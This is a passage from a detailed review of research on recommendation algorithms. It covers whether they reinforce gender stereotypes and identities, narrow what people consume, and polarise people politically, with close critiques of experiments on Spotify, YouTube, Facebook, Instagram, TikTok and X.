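The 202 students in the experiment each got three suggested majors from one of the systems. Wang and colleagues scored a major 1 if the student would consider it, 0 if not and 0.5 if the student didn't know. The average was 0.372 for the gender-based system and 0.279 for the other. Students gave an average of 0.364 to majors they thought their own gender dominated, 0.23 to those they thought the other gender dominated, and 0.342 to the rest. The students seem to have avoided the other gender's majors more than they sought out their own.

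The comparison between the systems is confounded because Wang and colleagues also removed the advantage of popular majors from the second system, which may have led it to suggest more obscure subjects. Both systems were very inaccurate (nDCG for the top three suggestions was 0.0009 and 0.0050), and 82% of the students had already settled on a major. The experiment also didn't measure self-image. A woman might turn down engineering because she expects to be outnumbered, without believing that she is less suited to it.

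The same caution applies to *Algorithms propagate gender bias in the marketplace with consumers' cooperation*. According to the University of Utah, the researchers changed one word in an advert, from "responsible" to "irresponsible", and platforms showed the negative version more often to women. This resembles the skewed delivery of job adverts. The researchers also found that people often clicked on the biased adverts, and they treat those clicks as acceptance of gender stereotypes. But a woman who clicks on an advert about irresponsible spending may want help with a bill.

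### Career advice and unflattering adverts

Recommendations can affect how people see themselves even when they don't refer to anything recent. Petro summarises an experiment in which French (2018) gave women career recommendations based on their whole Facebook history and found that these influenced how the women saw themselves. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues (2024) report that the recommendations could affect how women rated their own confidence and leadership skills.

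The change was greatest when the women attributed the recommendation to something in themselves, such as their interests or values, and smaller when they attributed it to chance, other users or the system's guesswork. This fits the idea that a label affects people only if they accept it. The pattern may also partly reflect existing differences between the women, since someone who already half-thinks of herself as a leader will find it easier to believe that a recommendation to lead reflects her real character.

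All the participants in French's experiment were women, but traditional stereotypes, if anything, associate confidence and leadership with men. The experiment therefore doesn't show women adopting a stereotype of women. A recommender could presumably use the same process to weaken a stereotype.

Petro then tested whether people also accept labels they would rather not have. The experiment had 120 participants, most of whom saw an advert for fitness classes after handing over their Instagram data. The flattering version was aimed at people who already worked out, while the unflattering one included the line "put the chips down and get off the couch". For each version, one group believed the advert was personalised and another didn't. A fifth group saw no advert.

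The results were mixed. Petro reports "some support" in the abstract for the idea that unflattering personalised adverts can temporarily change people's view of themselves, but refers in a footnote to "the lack of an effect". The footnote suggests a possible reason, which is that people may have doubted that an algorithm could judge their fitness from Instagram. In a pilot test, 104 people had rated the likelihood of this at an average of 4.52 on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7. Petro found no evidence that people's explanations for the advert made a difference, although they had in French's study. Petro also found no evidence that self-esteem made a difference, and a feeling of being observed did not explain the effect of personalisation.

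Petro modelled the adverts on those of Summers and colleagues, so the study partly tested whether their finding extends to new conditions, but it was too small to settle that question. If the five groups were equal, each had only 24 people, and comparing two of them would reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

### Finding an identity on TikTok, or losing one

People talk about TikTok's recommendations in terms of identity more than any others. Its For You page is a stream of videos, mostly from strangers, chosen mainly by an algorithm. For *The Algorithmic Crystal*, Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 students at three Californian colleges and universities. Many felt that the page reflected who they were, and they valued it for showing many sides of them at once. Those who complained about Instagram often said its recommendations focused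 on a single interest. One woman's were still full of Disney years after she had lost interest in it.

Almost all of these students understood that what they watched affected what they would see next, and some used this to correct what their feeds showed. A white participant who noticed that most of the people in her feed were white started liking videos by Black creators. Others felt uncomfortable when their feeds reflected habits they disliked in themselves, such as an interest in snack foods. A few wanted their feeds to match the person they hoped to be.

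Karizat and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, found more distrust among 15 TikTok users. These users believed that the algorithm sorted people by social identity and suppressed marginalised groups, which the researchers call the identity strainer theory. This is evidence of what users believe, not of how TikTok ranks videos. Some participants changed their behaviour to make the feed match how they saw themselves, or to resist the suppression they suspected. This is the reverse of identity reinforcement, in which people adjust themselves to fit the system's description.

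Teenagers may be more trusting. The Conversation's *Teens see social media algorithms as accurate reflections of themselves, study finds* describes interviews with 13- to 17-year-olds who believed their feeds showed who they were. When a video didn't fit, they dismissed it as a glitch. That should protect them from plainly wrong labels, but it would leave them open to slightly exaggerated ones.

The Advocate's *The first one to know you're gay?* reports on interviews with 20 LGBTQ+ residents of two Australian cities, aged 18 to 60. Several said the algorithm "knew" they were queer before they did. A 25-year-old lesbian from Newcastle had used an anonymous profile to watch videos while working out her sexuality. Some participants found local queer and trans communities through their feeds. Others were alarmed that an app was categorising them, and worried that it might reveal an identity they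 weren't ready to share.

TikTok recommends videos based on what people like and linger on, so these users had probably shown an interest in queer videos before their feeds filled up with them. Heggestad's *Coming Out through Algorithms* makes a related argument about the popular phrase "TikTok made me gay". The singer Sarah Barrios used the phrase in a short song about coming out as bisexual, but she also says in it that she always knew she wasn't straight. Heggestad accepts that recommendations affect how people understand themselves, but considers a simple cause-and-effect account misleading because it leaves out the user's own choices. On this reading, people can find a name for a feeling in their feed and see others who share it. This could be a large change for someone who knows nobody like that offline, even if the feeling isn't new.

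The same feed can give people a narrow version of their identity. *We're not all construction workers* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 Latinx TikTok users and a survey of 59 people. The users had built feeds that affirmed who they were, but violent content, stereotypes and wrong assumptions about language kept interrupting those feeds. The term "algorithmic compression" in the paper's subtitle refers to the way the platform reduces many different backgrounds to one. In *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* (2025), Black women and femmes who make videos say the platform forces them into a few standard stories about Black life.

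Recommendations can fit a person better when the system divides users more finely, as happened with one participant in the study by Lee and colleagues. She is Mexican and had found it hard to learn Spanish. TikTok led her to videos by "no sabo" kids, who are proud of being Mexican but don't speak Spanish well, and she enjoyed seeing how many of them there were. A system that treated all Mexican users as typical would have classed her as a Spanish speaker.

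People who feel reduced to a stereotype are not accepting it. Their complaints are evidence that feeds contain stereotypes and that these can hurt, but also that users don't simply absorb them. Stereotyped feeds may do more to change how people see others than how they see themselves. The students Lee and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as complex and changing, but often saw other people on the same "side" of TikTok as more one-dimensional.

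### What a causal test would need

Interviews can show that an experience occurs, what it means to people and what they do about it. They can also reveal things an experimenter wouldn't have thought to measure, such as users' efforts to retrain their feeds. But they can't show how common the experience is, or what would have happened without the recommendations. The Australian researchers spoke to people who already identified as LGBTQ+, so they would have missed anyone who got the same videos, wondered about their sexuality and concluded that they were straight. People also reconstruct their past when they explain who they are, and may exaggerate the algorithm's role to make a better story.

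A causal test would have to vary what people see separately from what they believe about it. Researchers could give some women a romance-heavy list of films and others a balanced one, and tell half of each group that the list reflects their own viewing and the other half that everyone gets the same list. If $\Delta$ is the average change in how strongly the women in a group describe themselves as romance fans, the effect of labelling is

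$$(\Delta_{\text{romance, personal}}-\Delta_{\text{balanced, personal}})-(\Delta_{\text{romance, general}}-\Delta_{\text{balanced, general}}) .$$

Subtracting the second bracket removes any change that comes only from seeing more romances. Another group could get the romance-heavy list with the explanation that women tend to like these films, to test the effect of a demographic label directly. A further group could be reminded of their own viewing, with no claim about how the service chose the list, to check for priming.

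The researchers would need to measure the women's self-image and viewing beforehand, and include women who watch little or no romance, since they don't already fit the stereotype. They would also have to offer the women an even choice of genres later, as in a test for preference drift. The study would need about 780 women in each of the four main groups, or some 3,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a labelling effect of 0.2 standard deviations. That is far more than Summers and colleagues had in their first experiment, but a small number for a streaming service.

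## Do recommendations narrow what people see and consume?

Recommendations narrow what people consume on some services and broaden it on others, and the result often depends on what researchers compare them with. On Spotify, people who got personal recommendations played a narrower mix of podcasts than people who were shown podcasts popular with their age group, gender and country. On a film site, users who followed recommendations lost less variety over time than users who ignored them. On YouTube, test accounts that clicked only on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real viewers whose histories they had copied.

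### Narrower, and either more alike or less alike

When a service narrows what each person consumes, it can make people more alike or less alike. Suppose one person on the invented film service watches 60% romance and 40% action, and another watches 40% romance and 60% action. Their viewing overlaps by 80%. If the service pushes each of them toward their favourite genre until that genre makes up 90% of what they watch, the overlap falls to 20%. If it pushes both toward action until action makes up 90%, each person's viewing is just as narrow, but the overlap rises to 100%.

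Broader consumption can also make people more alike, as when a fan of westerns and a fan of musicals both start watching the same hits. Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found something similar in a randomised experiment on sales. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports that recommendations left the variety of each person's purchases unchanged or increased it, but made purchases as a whole less diverse.

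### Films and music

*Exploring the filter bubble* (2014) examined real users of MovieLens, the film site that supplied the data for many of the gender studies. Communications of the ACM reports that the study covered 17 years of records. The researchers left out each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had chosen those films, and the next three months of ratings, when people might still be rating films they had seen before joining. They split the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were.

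The study compared users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who never took any, according to a summary by Nguyen (2014), who led it. Both the recommendations and the films people watched became narrower as people rated more films, but viewing narrowed less among those who followed the recommendations. If the researchers had looked only at the followers, they might have blamed the recommender for a decline that was larger among users who took no recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues' simulated listeners also lost variety when they followed no recommendations.

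Users chose whether to follow recommendations, so the followers may already have been more adventurous. The three-month rule also selects unusually committed users, since most of the MovieLens users that Fan and colleagues studied entered all their ratings within days. Nguyen's summary gives no results by age, gender or how unusual people's tastes were.

Recommendations can also give people more in common. *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, 2014) found this for music, using data from an add-on for Apple's iTunes that suggested artists similar to the one playing. On installation, the add-on collected the date on which the user had added each song to their library, so the researchers could also see what people had chosen before they got any recommendations. They compared 858 people who installed it in March 2007 with 858 similar people who installed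 it in May or later, looking at songs both groups added from January to April, when the second group had no recommendations.

If $O_x$ lists how many songs user $x$ added by each artist, the distance between two users is

$$1-\frac{O_x\cdot O_y}{\|O_x\|\,\|O_y\|}.$$

Someone who added three songs by one artist and four by another is at a distance of 0.2 from someone who added five songs, all by the second artist. Two people with no artists in common are at a distance of 1.

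The average distance between users fell from 0.9903 to 0.9842 among people who got recommendations, and from 0.9919 to 0.9910 among the others. This means average similarity rose by about 63% in the first group and 11% in the second, though most pairs of users still had almost nothing in common. People with the add-on added more songs, which made shared artists more likely, and their mix of artists also became more similar. Hosanagar and colleagues conclude that the add-on helped people discover new music.

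The study wasn't randomised, so people may have installed the add-on because they had become keener on new music. The researchers matched the two groups on the size and growth of their music libraries, but not on age or gender. The average distance also can't show whether fans of niche music moved toward the mainstream or mainstream listeners moved toward niche music.

### Personal lists against demographic lists

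The Spotify experiment is especially relevant to stereotyping because its comparison group got recommendations based on demographics. For two weeks in spring 2019, Spotify offered ten podcasts on an app shelf called "Podcasts to Try" to 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For about half of them, a neural network picked the podcasts using their music history and demographic information. The others got the ten podcasts most popular among users of their own gender, age band and country. Two genders, six age bands and 17 countries would make only 204 lists for almost 450,000 people.

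Holtz and colleagues measured the variety of a person's listening by its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_c s_c\ln s_c ,$$

where $s_c$ is the share of listening in category $c$, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who listens to only one category scores 0. An 80–20 split between two categories scores 0.50, and an even split scores 0.69.

Personal lists increased podcast plays by 29%. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personal lists than with demographic ones. Listeners' mixes of categories also differed more from one another, by about 6% on the researchers' measure. So each person's listening was narrower and listeners were less alike, the reverse of what Lee and Hosanagar found. The comparison may explain part of this, because a demographic list already gives everybody in a group the same podcasts, and replacing it with personal lists lets people diverge.

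The 6% figure does not show whether personal lists narrowed or widened the gap between men and women. It covers all listeners together, and people can become less alike within each gender whether the two averages move closer or apart. Holtz and colleagues adjusted their main estimates for age and gender but did not report separate effects for each group.

The drop in entropy also needs careful interpretation. Personal lists led 36% more people to play a podcast, so the listeners in the two groups weren't quite the same kind of people. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on those who would have played a podcast with either list, and it was still negative (−0.07). But a podcast can belong to several categories, so a person who plays just one podcast scores 0.69 if it has two category tags and 0 if it has one. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the drop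 comes from podcasts with fewer tags.

The shelf disappeared once someone had played or followed a podcast, so the experiment mainly tested how people start listening, not how years of recommendations affect them. During the two weeks, people with personal lists also chose slightly less varied podcasts elsewhere in the app (3.3% lower entropy). These effects shrank quickly or vanished after the experiment ended, although Spotify was also displaying podcasts less prominently by then.

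Anderson and colleagues (2020) also studied Spotify, but they observed users' listening instead of running an experiment. According to Holtz and colleagues, Anderson's team found that people's listening was more varied when they chose for themselves than when an algorithm chose. People whose listening became more varied did so by moving away from algorithmic recommendations. This fits the podcast result, but people may turn to algorithmic recommendations when they want more of the same. Claussen and colleagues (2019) provide stronger evidence from an experiment on a news site, also summarised by Holtz and colleagues. Personalisation made each reader's news less varied, even in sections that weren't personalised.

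### Political content on Facebook, Google and YouTube

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) studied whether Facebook users see news from the other political side. Holtz and colleagues cite them among researchers who attribute people's preference for agreeable content to their own choices, not to algorithms. Robertson and colleagues seem to have reached a similar result for Google, judging by the title of their 2021 paper, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. But *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) cites both papers to support the claim that recommenders push people toward uniform political content. The two readings are partly compatible, because an algorithm can narrow people's news a little even if their own choices narrow it more.

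On YouTube, extreme videos mostly reach people who have already sought them out. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues asked 1,181 Americans to install a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and those YouTube recommended. Between July and December 2020, 15% of participants watched a video from an "alternative" channel (a category close to what other researchers call "anti-woke") and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

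People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of those channels, and the equivalent figure for alternative channels was 93%. Only 3% of participants without any of these subscriptions watched a video from either kind of channel because YouTube had recommended it. Heavy viewers also tended to have scored high on hostile sexism in a survey two years earlier. The researchers' model predicts that people with the lowest score watch less than a minute of alternative videos a week and people with the highest watch 383 minutes, though the uncertainty range for the higher figure is 76 to 1,933 minutes.

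The recommender still often suggested more alternative and extremist videos to people who were already watching them. On pages showing an alternative video, 48% of recommendations led to another alternative video, and on pages showing an extremist video, 41% led to another extremist one. Pages showing other kinds of video very rarely recommended either. Chen and colleagues collected their data after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to promote less borderline content, so they can't rule out that it had drawn people in before then. The result also may not hold for TikTok, where the main feed depends much less on what people subscribe to.

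### Separating the algorithm from the viewer

Records of what people watched can't show what they would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to address this problem in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took 125 histories of 120 videos each from the browsing records of Americans in 2021 and 2022, and ran four accounts for each history. All four first watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about each. One account then watched the person's other 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations, one choosing the top video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video.

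On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the real person. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for people who watched the most far-right content. Histories with mostly far-right news made up 1.12% of the histories in the wider sample, so these viewers are a taste minority, and the recommendations moved them toward the majority. Many people would welcome this assimilation, but they might not welcome it for Stinson's reader of medieval Persian medical texts.

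YouTube also changed its recommendations when an account's viewing changed. After accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for accounts with a long far-right history.

The method has two weaknesses. Hosseinmardi and colleagues classified each history by all 120 videos, including the last 60, which they later compared with the recommendations. A history could therefore count as heavily far right partly because of those 60 videos, which would enlarge the gap. The real viewers had also been using YouTube's recommendations, so the comparison shows how following recommendations blindly differs from following them selectively, but not what people would watch without them.

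*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) found that changing recommendations made a difference to what people watched, even if their own preferences explain most of it. The study was a month-long randomised experiment with 2,142 frequent YouTube users. For two weeks, a browser extension played videos from reliable and politically balanced news channels in the background for some participants, so that YouTube would count news among their interests. Other participants saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a link to YouTube's news section. A control group saw no change.

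The background videos led YouTube to recommend more news, and people watched more of it, even after the two weeks were over. What they watched also leaned less toward their own political side, most clearly among conservatives. The banner had no detectable effect. Participants spent as much time on YouTube as before, so the extra news didn't drive them away. (It didn't change their political attitudes either.)

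The two YouTube experiments are compatible. Recommendations can be more moderate than what a committed partisan would choose and still include less news than ordinary users are willing to watch. Yu and colleagues call this second problem interest bias, a form of narrowing that studies of political slant can miss.

### Why the comparison can reverse the answer

Imagine a left-leaning user of a social network, and count how much of the political content they might see comes from the left.

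| Source of the content | Share from the left |
|---|---|
| Random posts from the whole network | 50% |
| The ranked feed | 75% |
| A chronological feed of accounts the user follows | 80% |
| Articles the user searches for | 90% |

The ranked feed shows this user a narrower range of politics than random posts would, but a broader range than a chronological feed or the user's own searches would. The comparison with random posts measures how far the feed departs from everything on offer. The comparison with the chronological feed isolates the effect of ranking and recommending, given whom the user already follows. The searches suggest what the user would see without a feed. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that earlier tests, in which accounts blindly followed YouTube's recommendations, found the recommendations politically biased. That can be true even if the recommendations are less biased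 than the viewer.

People also spend less time on a chronological feed. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments from 2020 in which Meta made its feeds partly chronological, and time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. A person could therefore see a larger share of posts from the other side but fewer of them. For example, if the share rose from 25% to 30% but the person saw 80 posts instead of 100, they would see 24 posts from the other side instead of 25.

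Shopping sites face the same problem when they estimate how many sales their recommendations cause. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and then clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper might have searched for a hat anyway, so estimates based on click counts, which attribute 10–30% of a site's activity to recommenders, are probably too high. Likewise, if a romance fan would have found the next romance without help, recommending it hasn't narrowed what she watches.

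In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest another comparison, between people who try to broaden their horizons and people who rely on the recommender. They simulated both kinds of user with a language model and divided the number of categories recommended to the explorers by the number recommended to the passive users. A ratio close to 1 means that exploring makes little difference, which they regard as a severe filter bubble. But a system that recommended at random would also score about 1, although it would confine nobody. Adding random items can even lower the ratio, which makes the bubble look worse. If explorers see six categories and passive users see four, the ratio is 1.5. If random items then add two categories for each group, it falls to 1.33. This may partly explain why Feng and colleagues found that a little randomness did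 not help.

### Giving readers control

User controls let people say what they want instead of leaving the system to infer it from clicks. In late 2021, Liu and colleagues tested such controls on 102 Americans, who each voted up or down on 30 political articles. Half could only vote, while the rest could also see what the recommender had inferred about them and use sliders to change the political stance and amount of news on each of 11 topics.

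The researchers scored each article from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative) and defined a list's extremeness as its articles' average distance from zero. They measured diversity separately as how evenly the articles were spread over the five possible scores. A list of only centrist articles has an extremeness of 0 and a diversity of 0. A list split equally between the two extremes has the maximum extremeness of 2 and a diversity of 0.43 out of 1.

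Readers with sliders whose lists started out moderately or highly extreme made them about 0.4 points less extreme, while similar readers without sliders changed theirs very little. Readers who started with the least extreme lists made them slightly more extreme. Diversity fell by about the same amount with sliders (0.17) as without (0.16). Many readers had moved toward the centre and stayed there, which reduced filter bubbles at the extremes but created one at the centre.

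These results are tentative because each subgroup had only about 17 people with sliders and 17 without. No difference between people with and without sliders remains significant after the correction for multiple tests that Liu and colleagues describe. They also grouped readers by their starting lists, not by gender, age or race. The evidence is clearer that people misjudged how diverse their own lists were. Readers without sliders mostly agreed that they had seen diverse articles, but far fewer agreed after seeing a chart of the articles' political stances.

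El Malki and colleagues went further with Bonsai, a system that lets people create their own feeds by describing what they want in ordinary language. A language model suggests sources and rules, which the user can edit, and then scores posts from 0 to 10 for how well they fit. Fifteen users of the social network Bluesky tried it for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds.

Some participants used it to broaden what they saw. One got articles from newspapers they didn't usually follow, and another found people they would never have come across otherwise. But 15 of the feeds included instructions to remove or reduce something, such as politics, "outrage-farming" or any mention of the US. One participant asked for neutral sources, said a little liberal bias was fine and ruled out conservative outlets.

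The researchers interviewed participants but did not measure how varied the feeds were, so it is unclear which tendency was stronger. Of the fifteen participants, all but one were academics, and six found that their first feed fell short of what they wanted. Writing the rules also made some people uneasy about their preferences. One said they were always creating an echo chamber in ordinary feeds, but that "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules".

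## Do recommendation algorithms polarise people politically?

In most randomised experiments, changing what an algorithm shows people has had no detectable effect on political polarisation. A few experiments found an effect of a degree or two on a 100-degree scale, usually when they changed how much hostile, constructive or cross-party content people saw. X's own algorithm moved some users' opinions to the right but did not detectably change how they felt about the two parties.

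Researchers can use viewing records and test accounts to see which posts people get, but to find out whether those posts change anyone's mind, they have to alter the feeds of a randomly chosen group and survey everyone in the study afterwards. They usually measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55. The gap can shrink because people warm to the other party or because they cool toward their own.

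Many studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta researchers changed the feeds of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. According to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), Andy Guess and 16 other academics took part, and the first four papers came out in July 2023. The academics had the final say on the analysis and took no money from Meta, and Meta could not block publication.

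In an experiment on more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number of Instagram users, Guess and colleagues (2023) tested replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. People with the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, according to Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. But Guess and colleagues detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes in surveys between two weeks and three months after the change.

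Another of the experiments, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested the idea of an echo chamber more directly. It studied 23,377 American Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. An internal Facebook classifier estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and scored pages and groups by the politics of the people who followed or shared them. For half of the participants, the researchers moved all content from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed, whether or not it was political.

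The share of posts from like-minded sources fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Sources from the other side made up less than half of the difference, with their share rising from 20.7% to 27.9%. Sources with no clear leaning made up the rest. People also saw slightly less uncivil content (2.81% of posts instead of 3.15%). They were more likely than people in the control group to react to the like-minded posts they did see.

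Nyhan and colleagues compared the groups on eight political measures after the election, including affective polarisation, extremity of opinions and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The exception was how consistently people favoured candidates from their own ideological side, which was 0.056 SD higher (range 0.001 to 0.111) among those who saw fewer like-minded posts, so if anything these people became slightly more partisan. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of the eight measures.

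The percentages make the change in political content look larger than it was. Participants saw an average of 143 like-minded posts a day in the control group and 92 in the other group. For the median American user, only about 7% of posts were about politics. If that share also applied to the 51 missing posts, people missed about four political posts a day from their own side. The real number was probably somewhat higher, because the participants saw more political content than most users. Nyhan and colleagues targeted all posts because even a friend's holiday pictures can signal political identity, but testing a reduction of this size can't show what a much larger one would do.

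The researchers reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it because they thought it would be unethical to risk polarising people, so it's still possible that adding such content does more harm than removing it does good.

### The dispute over the Meta experiments

Facebook's emergency measures around the 2020 election changed the feed while the experiments were running, an objection Bagchi and colleagues raised in a 2024 letter to *Science*. Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with the ranked feed Facebook was using at the time. If the measures made that ranked feed less inflammatory than usual, the experiment could have missed a harmful effect of the ordinary algorithm.

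The comparison is valid for those months because the researchers assigned people at random, but it may not hold for other periods. The letter also seems, from its title, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, to be mainly about false news rather than how people feel about the other party. Gauthier and colleagues cite the letter when they warn that a platform can change its algorithm during any study without telling the researchers.

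Another criticism is that the experiments were too short. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effect of changing Facebook's ranking for a month and a half at less than 0.03 standard deviations, and compares this with a nationwide increase in affective polarisation of 1.1 standard deviations. It concludes that the experiments were not big enough to test whether social media contributed substantially to that increase, although it gives other reasons to doubt that social media did.

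A rough calculation supports the first part of this argument. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades. Even if Facebook's algorithm caused all of that rise, its effect over three months would be about 0.15 degrees. A three-month experiment would probably find no effect, unless changing the feed also undid the effects of earlier years.

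These experiments also changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users, so they could not affect what people post. If a platform rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may write more of them, and even people with a chronological feed will see them. Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that the study by Guess and colleagues could not measure this effect.

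### News from the other side

Levy (2021) asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets whose political leaning opposed their own. According to Stray and colleagues, the request reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 SD, or 0.96 degrees on the feeling thermometer. The change was small, but it came from a single request that people could have ignored.

Bail and colleagues reported in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The effect may depend on whether people see a newspaper article or an insult, so the share of posts from the other party isn't necessarily a good guide to how those posts affect polarisation.

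### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built their own video site to test slanted recommendations and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. The first three are the experiments with 7,851 people that Pappalardo and colleagues mention in their survey, but only 6,044 remained after Liu and colleagues removed repeat participants and people who did nothing on the site.

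Participants in these three experiments answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage and came back a week later to watch videos on the same topic. The researchers chose the first video. Liberals and conservatives got one from their own side, while moderates got a liberal or conservative one at random. Everyone then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. The balanced version recommended two videos from each side, while the slanted version recommended three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other. People could skip ahead after 30 seconds, and the average session lasted 23 minutes.

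This was a weaker slant than it sounds. If someone starts with a liberal video and then picks at random from slanted recommendations, the chance that their $k$th choice is liberal is

$$\frac12+\left(\frac12\right)^{k+1},$$

which is 75% for the first choice, 63% for the second, 56% for the third and 53% for the fourth. The slant fades because a single conservative choice turns the next recommendations conservative. On average, 62% of the four choices would be liberal, compared with 50% in the balanced version, a difference of less than half a video per person.

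The slanted version raised the share of watched videos that came from the viewer's own side by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. But on an index of policy opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, about the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. Liu and colleagues found no consistent effect on affective polarisation.

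The researchers could also estimate how large an effect they might have missed. For conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) went up to 0.04, equivalent to 16% of people moving one step to the right on every five-point question in the index.

Among moderates given slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. Among moderates given balanced recommendations, there was no discernible difference. This could mean that slanted recommendations help an early impression last, but finding a significant effect in one group and not in the other doesn't by itself show that the effect differs between them.

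Some critics of YouTube worry less about one-sided recommendations than about "rabbit holes", in which the videos become increasingly extreme. Liu and colleagues analysed transcripts and found that YouTube's recommendations tended to lead from extreme videos to slightly milder ones, so they constructed rabbit holes themselves for their fourth experiment, with 1,032 people. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase had no detectable effect on their opinions.

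The sessions were too short to show slow effects, and the recommendations were not based on people's viewing histories. The results still count against the claim that slanted recommendations quickly radicalise ordinary viewers, at least on these two topics.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The participants in the Meta experiments had used a ranked feed before the researchers removed it. If the algorithm had already influenced them, three months without it might not undo that. Gauthier and colleagues were able to test this on X, formerly Twitter, because its users could choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). The algorithmic feed added posts from accounts that people didn't follow and moved other posts up or down.

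The polling company YouGov recruited active X users in the United States in July 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. This created two experiments. Some of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and some of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithm switched it off. The rest of each group kept the feed they already had.

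About 85% of participants said they had stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The table shows the effect, in standard deviations, of assigning people to switch feeds. For political views, positive numbers mean a move to the right.

| Outcome | Switching on | 95% interval | Switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 | 0.04 |
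| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 | 0.01 |
| All political views combined | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | about −0.04 to 0.03 | 0.00 |

(The last interval is an estimate from the p-value that Gauthier and colleagues report.)

People who switched the algorithm on were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. About 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

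Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. The combined measure of political views moved by +0.02, whereas cancelling the effect of switching the algorithm on would have taken a move of about −0.12. This gives some support to the idea that removing an algorithm is a poor test of the effect it had when it was introduced.

### How the accounts people follow can preserve the effect

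Participants could install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and chronological feeds, whichever one they were using. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones. The liberal share differed less, at 33.0% compared with 32.0%. The algorithmic feeds had more posts from political activists (27.3% compared with 21.5%) and fewer from news organisations (11.3% compared with 26.7%).

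Both kinds of feed still contained more liberal posts than conservative ones, which is unsurprising because 46% of the participants were Democrats and only 21% were Republicans. The algorithm made conservative posts somewhat more common and replaced much of the news with activist posts and entertainment.

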